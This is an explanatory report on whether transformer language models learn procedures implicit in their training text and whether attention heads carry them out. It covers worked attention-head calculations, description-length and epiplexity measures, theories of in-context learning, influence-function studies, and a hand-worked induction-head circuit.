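# Do transformers learn the algorithms implicit in their training text, and does attention carry them?

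## The claim and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that, given the start of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, scoring it only on how well it predicts the next token. Nearly all current models share a design from 2017, the transformer. Its characteristic component is attention, which lets the network collect information from earlier places in a text for use at a later one. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the idea of attention to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, worked on translating English into French. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for translation, and neural networks looked promising because they could learn "quasi-rules"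 from pairs of example sentences.

Transformers are trained to predict the next token, without any instruction to learn rules. Yet researchers who examine their trained weights have found attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, whose behaviour a person can state as a rule in one sentence. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. One explanation is that human text has algorithmic structure, meaning regularities that a short procedure can predict but that would otherwise require a much longer table of memorised cases. On this account, training turns that structure into operations on vectors inside the attention layers.

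### Four premises

The explanation joins four statements, and any of them could fail while others held.

1. **Structure.** Text contains regularities that a short procedure predicts.
2. **Expression.** Attention can carry out such procedures as operations on vectors.
3. **Training.** Gradient training on next-token loss finds weights that carry them out.
4. **Dependence.** The predictions of trained models depend on those procedures.

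Expression is a claim about what is possible, so someone could prove it by setting the weights by hand, without showing that training ever reaches such weights. Training could also hold while Dependence fails, because a model might learn a copying head and still make most of its predictions by other means.

The report also needs to explain why Training should hold, because the training score depends only on the model's predictions, and a store of memorised continuations that gave the same probabilities would score equally well. Limited storage is part of the explanation. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. A verbatim table of the training text wouldn't fit in that space, but a compressed table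 of the most common fragments might, and so might a large set of rough rules of thumb. Limited storage alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would learn the procedure that a person would call the right one.

The same interview contains perhaps the most explicit statement of the whole claim. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, says that pretraining has two unrelated effects. It gives the network knowledge, and it exposes the network to algorithmic patterns in internet text, which "boots up all these little circuits and algorithms" inside it. These include the ones for in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using information in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls a "cognitive core". He does not single out attention, and he made the remark in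 conversation, without an experiment behind it. His earlier essay on "Software 2.0" contains a related idea. Simon Willison, in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, quotes the essay's central image, in which training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

### From text to vectors and back

A transformer works on lists of numbers, so the first step replaces each token with a vector. The network looks up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls this step "vectorization". The row is the same wherever the token appears, so the network needs another way to represent word order. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes one method, in which the network combines the token's vector with a position vector from a second learned matrix,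 which covers positions up to some maximum length. Most recent models instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention layer by an amount that depends on position.

From then on, every position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless some layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

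The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions. A feed-forward layer (or MLP) then processes each position separately, by multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplying by a second matrix. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 pairs. Ellie Pavlick (2024) describes the arrangement in programming terms, in which positions are registers, attention heads read and write between them, and feed-forward layers add information from training that isn't in the prompt. This is a useful starting point, though how cleanly real models divide the work this way is an empirical question.

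After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Training compares the probabilities with the token that really came next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the next-token loss is

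$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) points out that training produces all $T$ predictions in parallel, since the true preceding text is available at every position. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the text, and that the expected loss, multiplied by the length of the text, equals the text's unpredictability (its entropy) plus a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. The expected loss therefore has a minimum, and a model can get closer to it only by predicting more like the source of the text, whatever method it uses to compute its predictions.

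Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. One training step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L$, where $\eta$ is a small number. In practice, each step uses only a small sample of the text, and training takes many steps.

### One attention head, worked through

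An attention layer contains several heads, which run side by side and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head has four matrices of weights. Given the stream vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it computes for each position a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Its output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}.$$

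The names "query", "key" and "value" come from search engines. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are a softmax over these match scores, so for each $i$ they add up to 1. The dimension of the query and key vectors is $d$, often 64 or 128, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range where training stays stable.

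Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two products. The query-key circuit, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, computes a match score from the vectors at two positions, and these scores determine where the head attends. The output-value circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The two circuits are separable in that, with the attention weights fixed at their values for a particular text, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

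In the text "dogs often bark", each word can be given a two-dimensional vector whose first entry marks nouns and whose second marks verbs. "Dogs" is then $(1,0)$, "often" is $(0,0)$ and "bark" is $(0,1)$. The head in this example matches verbs with nouns because its $W_Q$ swaps the two entries. $W_Q$ also multiplies them by 2.94, a number chosen to make the results round, and $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged.

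At "bark" the query is $(2.94, 0)$. Its products with the three keys are 2.94, 0 and 0. Division by $\sqrt 2$ gives 2.08, 0 and 0, and the exponentials are 8, 1 and 1. These add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The output is

$$0.8\,(1,0)+0.1\,(0,0)+0.1\,(0,1)=(0.8,\,0.1).$$

Adding this to the residual stream changes the vector at "bark" from $(0,1)$ to $(0.8,1.1)$. A later layer can then read from this position that the word is a verb with a noun before it. If $W_O$ had reversed the sign, the attention weights would have been the same, but the head would have subtracted the noun marker instead of adding it.

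The same matrices give the results at the other two positions.

| Token | Vector | Query | Weights on "dogs", "often", "bark" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 2.94) | 1, –, – | (1, 0) |
| often | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, – | (0.5, 0) |
| bark | (0, 1) | (2.94, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.8, 0.1) |

In the row for "often", the query is empty and matches nothing, but the head still delivers half a noun marker because the weights have to add up to 1. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, count this among the unexplained parts of the standard formula, which has no setting for reading nothing. They also note that the formula doesn't account for order. In the example, "often dogs bark" would give "bark" the same output, so the network has to supply position separately.

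None of the four matrices carries an index for position. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the stream vectors, the head's entire computation is

$$\text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q^{\top}W_KX^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)X\,(W_OW_V)^{\top},$$

where the softmax runs along each row and skips later positions. Programmers call code "vectorized" when it applies one operation to a whole array in place of a loop over the entries, and a rule in attention is vectorized in this sense. The result is the same as running the calculation for "bark" once per token. A verb-to-noun rule that training builds from errors at position 3 therefore also operates at position 300, at no extra cost in weights, whereas a table with a separate entry for each position would have to learn it 300 times. The gain applies across positions only. Layers still run one after another, so a procedure whose steps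 depend on earlier results needs depth.

### Algorithm, heuristic and lookup table

*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that transform inputs into outputs. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes a long list of memorised answers. Such a lookup table stores one answer per case, so it grows with the number of cases and has no answer for cases outside it. An algorithm for a task is short by comparison and gives the right answer over the task's whole range. A heuristic is also short, but it relies on a cue that only tends to accompany the right answer.

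An example with names shows the difference. Quanta Magazine (2022) uses the invented surname "Gigamuru" to make the point that memorisation cannot complete a name that never occurred in training. Suppose that each name is a single token, that a text ends with "Ada", and that the task is to give the surname this Ada had earlier in the text. Consider three ways of doing it:

- a table of name pairs from the training text, with the entry "Ada → Lovelace";
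- the heuristic "repeat the most recent surname";
- the algorithm "find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and give the token that followed it".

| Text | Table | Heuristic | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace wrote. Ada … | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Ada Gigamuru wrote. Ada … | Lovelace | Gigamuru | Gigamuru |
| Ada Gigamuru met Ben Smith. Ada … | Lovelace | Smith | Gigamuru |

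All three give the same answer on the first text, so a correct answer there doesn't show which mechanism produced it. The new name exposes the table, which has no entry for it. Exposing the heuristic requires a text where its cue leads to a wrong answer, and an experimenter has to think of the heuristic before building such a text. Whether a rule counts as a heuristic or an algorithm also depends on the task, since "repeat the most recent surname" is a correct algorithm for finding the most recent surname.

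Attention can store tables as well as procedures. Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. A model with a single attention layer amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the present one jointly raise the probability of a third. One head's output-value circuit would have about 2.5 billion entries if written out over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The head stores these triples in compressed form, as one table for where to look and another for what to copy, and the compression causes errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The distinction between tables and procedures is not sharp even in these models, because most heads used much of their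 capacity to copy whatever suitable token they attended to, which is already a crude general rule. In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, and Elhage and colleagues describe the result as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

### How the published versions differ

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), François Chollet takes a position between the table and the algorithm. He starts from a 2013 result by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, who trained word vectors to reflect which words occur together. They found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Adding the "gender vector", "woman" minus "man", is a very small function on vectors. Chollet proposes that language models, which have far more layers and are trained on far more text, hold millions of much more complicated functions of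 this kind, which he calls "vector programs". A prompt acts as a query to this store. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

The program store Chollet describes is continuous and works by interpolation. A slightly reworded prompt retrieves a slightly different program, and points between two stored items also yield results, some useful and some false. He offers this as one mental model among several. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) links the continuity to attention in particular, because each attention layer makes new vectors as weighted combinations of old ones.

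Chollet accepts that training on human text yields programs, but he doubts that they are exact. His test case in *Deep Learning with Python* is adding numbers written as strings of digits. He writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional errors, because it interpolates between sums it has seen and has not encoded the carrying procedure taught in primary school. The error rates he gives for large language models describe older systems, but his argument about mechanism doesn't depend on them. He holds that a chain of continuous transformations is a poor fit for step-by-step discrete logic.

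That argument shows only that a head can blend tokens, not that it must. If we multiply $W_Q$ by ten in the "dogs often bark" head, the formula is still continuous, but the weight on each of the two wrong tokens drops from 0.1 to about one part in a billion, so in practice the head selects the noun. Whether a given model blends or selects depends on its trained weights, so we have to inspect them to find out.

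Chollet later narrowed his view of what such a store can do. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he describes earlier language models as limited to "memorize, fetch, apply", and cites their scores on a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where GPT-4o reached 5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit. He speculates that o3 searches through possible written chains of reasoning and so assembles new programs from stored ones. If he is right, the new program exists in the text the model writes for itself, whereas the four premises concern the weights and what attention heads do in a single pass through the layers.

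A weaker version appears in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a paper on whether chatbot output has meaning. It argues that optimising attention gradually lets a model, over vast amounts of data, identify patterns that span long stretches of text and tie them to particular predictions. A table of skip-trigrams would fit that description. The paper's claim amounts to something like Structure and Training for patterns in general, and it leaves open whether any of those patterns is a procedure.

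Eberle and colleagues treat the question as open. They argue that the field has studied isolated mechanisms and neglected the algorithms these mechanisms might form. They propose a research programme, AlgEval, for finding "algorithmic primitives" (small reusable operations) and studying how models combine them. They write that it remains unclear whether the ability to combine primitives emerges from training on next-token prediction, even with a trillion tokens of suitable data.

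The case study by Eberle and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognise an algorithm inside a model. They gave two sizes of Llama 3.1 a description of rooms and the connections between them, and asked whether a path led to a goal room. They tested two classical search procedures as hypotheses. Breadth-first search visits every room one step away before any room two steps away, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another. In the smaller model, the final token gave more attention to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and more to rooms on the wrong path in only three. But when the researchers treated the pair of rooms with the most similar vectors in each layer as one search step, the resulting sequence matched neither procedure. On average, 18% of the steps fitted breadth-first search and 24% fitted depth-first search, and the larger model's steps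 fitted no better.

The case study concludes that the models do not search exhaustively and instead shift attention step by step towards the goal. The mismatch is evidence against a search that takes one step per layer, but weaker evidence against search in general, since a network could examine several rooms within one layer or represent a visited room by something other than the similarity of two vectors. The study also did not alter any head to see whether the answers changed, so it leaves Dependence untested.

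## What counts as algorithmic structure in text

The Structure premise is that text contains regularities a short procedure predicts. It needs testing, even though cookbooks and program code are full of procedures, because "algorithms in text" can mean at least three things and the explanation depends on only one of them.

### Description, output and prediction

A text can describe a procedure, as a recipe or a worked sum does. A worked sum for (7 − 4) × 7, for example, might read "take 4 from 7, which leaves 3, and multiply 3 by 7 to get 21."

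A text can also be the output of a procedure, like a list of surnames sorted by a spreadsheet. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "procedural data" only for this kind, meaning data generated by explicit algorithms.

Finally, a procedure can predict a text well even if the writer didn't follow it. A novelist who repeats the name "Ada Gigamuru" after 90 pages doesn't look up its earlier occurrence, but a reader who looked it up after seeing "Ada" would predict "Gigamuru". Grammar has similar examples. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, and nested brackets close in the reverse of their opening order.

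The explanation requires text that can be predicted by following a procedure, because the training loss depends only on prediction. It isn't enough for the text to describe a procedure or to come from a program. Knowing how to bake helps only a little in guessing the wording of a recipe, and some programs produce output that no practical learner can predict. But the categories overlap. In the worked sum, "21" follows from the digits before it, so a reader who can multiply will predict it. Predicting it without multiplying would require a table with an entry for every product.

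### Measuring structure by description length

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how short a procedure can be. For a string $x$, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a program a few dozen characters long, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same idea. Solomonoff induction weights every program whose output begins with the text so far by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible next symbol. Short programs therefore dominate the prediction. No computer can carry this out exactly, because no general method determines which programs ever produce the required output.

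A more practical measure compares the members of a limited set of models. Each model $H$ has a cost in two parts,

$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the other term is the number needed to specify the data once the model is known. Suppose that each of 1,000 documents introduces a person with an invented name and uses the full name five times. Given names and surnames are single tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and no name occurs in two documents. Specifying one token without any help takes about 15.6 bits. The surnames then cost the following, if we assume that a copying program takes 500 bits.

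| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the surnames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | about 0 | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Table of name pairs | 31,200 | 0 | 31,200 |
| Copy what followed last time | 500 | 15,600 | 16,100 |

The copying rule still requires encoding each surname once, at its first appearance. Another 1,000 documents with new names would add 31,200 bits to the table and nothing to the rule, and this difference in growth makes repeated names algorithmic structure. But the comparison depends on the collection. If all 1,000 documents were about Ada Lovelace, a table with one entry would take 31 bits and be a much shorter description than the copying rule.

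### Why a short program can offer nothing to learn

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor guide to what a real learner can find. A clear example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of 256 bits, for instance, into a million bits. The program and seed together are a short description of the output, but by definition no algorithm that runs in feasible (polynomial) time can distinguish the output from coin flips by more than a negligible margin.

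So no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. If one could, we could tell pseudorandom output from real coin flips by counting its correct guesses on an unknown sequence. A learner could use the short description only by finding the seed, and there are $2^{256}$ seeds to try. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. They admit only programs that run within a time limit $T$ and choose the one with the lowest two-part cost for data $X$:

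$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\bigr\}.$$

The length of this program, $|P^{*}|$, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy is close to the full length of the output and that the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The epiplexity is small because the best model within the compute limit is "every bit is a fair coin", which is a very short program.

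Finzi and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment with cellular automata. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify any rule. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. With rule 15, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off because there was little to learn. With rule 30, the loss did not fall. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the models learned more. The three rules were equally long and ran for the same number of steps, but they gave the models very different amounts of structure to learn.

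The area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. A stricter method, which encodes a student model as it learns from a teacher's samples, typically gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web text, chess games and small images at the same computing budget. Web text had the most epiplexity and images had the least, and over 99% of the information in the images counted as random. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

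This supports Structure only in part, because epiplexity is a program length and does not distinguish between kinds of content. A stored fact about geography adds to it just as a piece of a copying procedure does, and a general rule adds very little because it is short. Another experiment with rule 54 shows how misleading epiplexity can be. In models that predicted the final row directly, it kept rising with the computing budget. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself. The high epiplexity of web text therefore shows that there is a lot to learn from it, but not how much of that is procedure.

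### Two theories of why context helps prediction

Copying a name is a single narrow procedure. Two theories try to explain why ordinary text should favour a broader ability, inferring a task from context. Each derives in-context learning from an assumption about what makes people's writing coherent.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every document has a hidden "concept" that stays fixed throughout. In a Wikipedia biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. Their formal version is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states in which each state sets the probabilities of the next state and of the visible token. The concept determines the transitions between states. A predictor that has seen part of a document does best by averaging over concepts according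 to how well each fits:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\,p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\,d(\text{concept}).$$

A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No biography jumps from one person to another like this, so the prompt is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor still settles on the right concept if each example adds more evidence for it than the jumps can remove. Suppose that every example is eight times as likely under the biography concept as under a rival, and that each jump reduces that ratio by at most a factor of two. If the two concepts started out equally likely, the odds after five examples would be at least 1,024 to 1 in favor of the biography concept.

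The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of such chains and that the model fits their distribution exactly. It also assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in training and allows every transition between hidden states. Finally, it assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is not strong evidence for a wrong concept.

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset to this design, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Transformers trained on it became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. When the training data had only one concept, or random transitions, extra examples didn't help. The models also failed on concepts absent from training, so they had learned to choose among the concepts in their training data.

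The dataset provides little evidence that attention plays a special role. With the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM without attention (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time) reached 95.8% accuracy, while a transformer of about the same size reached 60.2% and one four times as large reached 84.7%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later extends the Bayesian account from toy data to large language models.

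People can get models to do tasks that no training document contained, which a fixed set of tasks can't explain. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, instead assume that a grammar generates text from reusable operations, which it can apply to different objects and combine in open-ended ways. If training text mentions capitals in some places and contains lists in others, the prompt "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru" has a short explanation as a list of countries with their capitals. Treating the pairs as coincidences would require specifying each one separately, so an ideal predictor gives the list explanation more weight and continues with "Lima".

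Their main theorem puts this in terms of description length. Let $D$ be the size of the grammatical tree that expresses the task, and let $R_n$ be the extra description needed to repeat an operation on $n$ different objects. Over prompts of increasing length, up to $n$ pairs, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most a constant times

$$R_n + D.$$

Every mistake gives the predictor some information about the task, and the predictor needs only a limited amount of information to identify a task with a short description. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the average error falls towards zero.

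The theorem therefore depends on how easily the grammar can repeat an operation. $R_n$ is infinite for an ordinary context-free grammar, which can nest phrases but can't make one phrase copy another of arbitrary content. Hahn and Goyal point to constructions in natural language that go further, such as lists and sentences like "Ann ordered tea, Ben coffee and Cem water", where one verb applies to several pairs of people and drinks. They argue that Xie and colleagues rely on a special case of the same property, because the hidden states in Xie and colleagues' model can move from one person to another while the type of document stays the same.

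Hahn and Goyal prove their result for an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity, so they also trained real transformers in a small world of 30 objects and 10 functions. A model trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models couldn't solve the test tasks. Another, trained on lists of inputs and outputs, learned only to evaluate single functions. Models trained on documents from a small compositional language reached near-perfect accuracy on simple tasks and above-chance accuracy on harder ones. They could also combine two functions that no training document had used together.

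These documents resemble programs more than prose. They have loops and conditions but no shared vocabulary or grammar, and they are more repetitive than human writing. The experiment shows that compositional training text can be sufficient for in-context learning, but the theory doesn't settle whether English has enough of this structure.

### Do models use the procedures that text describes?

Text that describes procedures could still matter a great deal if models learn to apply what it describes. The most direct evidence comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked which pretraining documents made a model's answers more likely. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, which nobody can afford to do for millions of documents. Influence functions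 estimate the result from gradients instead:

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the current weights. The score is high when a training step on the document would also make the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored 5 million pieces of pretraining text (about 2.5 billion tokens) against 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose problem types that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

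If a model answered sums by looking them up, the documents containing those sums should rank among the most influential. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they contained it in only two cases with the smaller model and none with the larger. The researchers did find answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

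Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either, although the researchers attributed some of the correlation between slope questions to the way the steps were laid out. Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the information in the answer.

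This is good evidence that the models did not retrieve stored answers to these problems. It is weaker evidence that they learned an algorithm, because a rule of thumb shared by all slope questions would also make the same documents useful for all of them. If the models relied on very rare documents, the small random sample of training data would miss most of them. Ruis and colleagues consider such reliance unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning, the later training on instructions, though fine-tuned models generated the answers.

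The most important limit for the role of attention is that Ruis and colleagues scored only the feed-forward weights and treated attention as fixed, to make the calculation feasible. Their results are evidence about what the models learned from, but they can't show whether any attention head contains a procedure.

Two later studies extend the method. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (ICML 2025) traces influence to the worked reasoning used in training after pretraining. Difficult maths examples helped with both maths and code, while easy coding tasks helped most with code. Changing the mix of difficulties accordingly raised one 7-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 20%, a gain of only three correct answers out of 30. On a coding test, the gain was 1.5 percentage points.

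Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, consider influence scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support an ability. They sorted the pretraining text of OLMo3-7B, a model with public training data, into 576 groups by topic and format, and added up the influence within each group. The influential groups for questions about social situations differed from those for questions about science. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for the social questions, damaged the matching ability more than making it unlearn random text from within a topic. This partly tests whether the attribution is causal, a check that Ruis and colleagues had run only on fine-tuning data. But a topic is a much coarser unit than a procedure, and the links between topics and abilities differed between models trained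 on different collections.

### The view that a language model only models its corpus

Some critics hold that such findings show only the make-up of the training text. Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes calling language models "corpus models" and supports the name with an argument from program code. Language models write code with very few syntax errors, and programming languages have explicit grammars by design. If success with English showed that English has no underlying grammar, success with Python would show the same of Python, which is absurd. Success alone is therefore not evidence about the rules behind a language. Veres adds that the models' performance varies with the quality and diversity of their training corpus. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly holds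 that these systems model texts and, through texts, recorded human experience.

The coding models that Veres discusses are long out of date, but his argument starts from their success, so later progress only helps it. Its weak point is his further claim that the models produce correct syntax without having learned a grammar. He adopts this as the simplest hypothesis and doesn't test it by examining weights. The models' dependence on their corpus can't establish the claim either, because a rule learned from a corpus can apply beyond it. For example, a copying rule learned from a corpus can complete a surname that the corpus never contained.

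Klein (2025) bases the corpus view on the architecture in *What do Language Models Model?*, which he archived as a draft he was not entirely happy with. Human language processing needs structures richer than a list, such as trees. Positions in a transformer can't attend to later ones, so the vectors for "To fish, you" are the same whether the sentence continues "need a rod" or "are a giant", even though only those later words show whether "fish" is a verb or a noun. Klein infers that transformers probably can't build such trees. He allows that later positions could hold the structure of everything before them, but sees no obvious mechanism for it. Attention is at least a candidate mechanism, since a later position can attend to the vector at "fish" and record whether the word is a verb or a noun.

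Klein's own account of what transformers do fits the Structure premise well. He suggests that they track the states of an automaton that could have produced the corpus. An automaton is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads each symbol. He notes that a lookup table could do the same for texts of limited length but would be absurdly large. An automaton much smaller than the table is a short procedure that predicts text. On this version of the corpus view, the model does not work as people do but could still have learned algorithms.

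One reply to the corpus view appeals to what researchers have seen inside models. *Modelling Language* (2024) argues that attention heads appear sensitive to grammatical relations between words, which is some reason to treat the models as models of a public language. However, evidence of this sensitivity does not test the Dependence premise.

Finzi and colleagues give a stronger reply, questioning whether matching a corpus limits a model to the methods that produced it. They generated sequences from random tables of the probabilities that one of eight symbols follows another. Each training example began with part of its table and continued with 512 symbols drawn using the whole table. The generating program only had to look up probabilities, but a predictor had to estimate the missing part of the table by counting which symbols had followed which so far. The transformers' final loss matched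 the theoretical value for a predictor that uses the visible part and estimates the rest from context, although the generating program did no estimation.

The same gap exists in a detective story, an example that Finzi and colleagues take from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The author may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

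## How two attention heads carry out a copying rule

The copying rule that completes a repeated surname is the best understood rule that attention carries out. Researchers have found heads that implement it in language models with two to 40 layers, and the circuit is small enough to work through by hand.

### The rule on five tokens

Given the text "a b c a b", in a vocabulary of three tokens, the copying rule should predict "c", because "c" followed the earlier "b". A transformer can follow this rule with two heads: a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

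In this example, the vector at each position has six entries. The first three encode the token itself, with $a=(1,0,0)$, $b=(0,1,0)$ and $c=(0,0,1)$. These are "one-hot" vectors, meaning that each has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The last three entries are for the previous token and start at zero.

The previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. Its query-key circuit depends only on position, so its attention pattern is the same whatever the tokens are. Its output-value circuit copies the previous token's vector into the second slot of the current position. At position 3, which holds "c", it adds $(0,1,0)$, so the vector there now represents "c, preceded by b". Position 1 has nothing before it, so we assume its second slot stays empty.

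The induction head's query at the last position is the token slot, which is $(0,1,0)$ for "b". Its keys are the previous-token slots. The dot product of query and key is 1 at position 3 and 0 everywhere else. The head's weights scale these products by $\beta$, which includes the division by $\sqrt d$ and determines how sharply the head selects. With $\beta=5$, the exponentials of the scaled products are 148.4 at position 3 and 1 at the other four positions.

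| Position | Token | Previous-token slot | Score from the last "b" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | b | a | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | c | b | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | a | c | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | b | a | 0 | 0.007 |

The output-value circuit copies the token slot of whatever the head attends to, so the output is 0.974 "c" and 0.013 each "a" and "b". The unembedding matrix turns this into a high score for "c".

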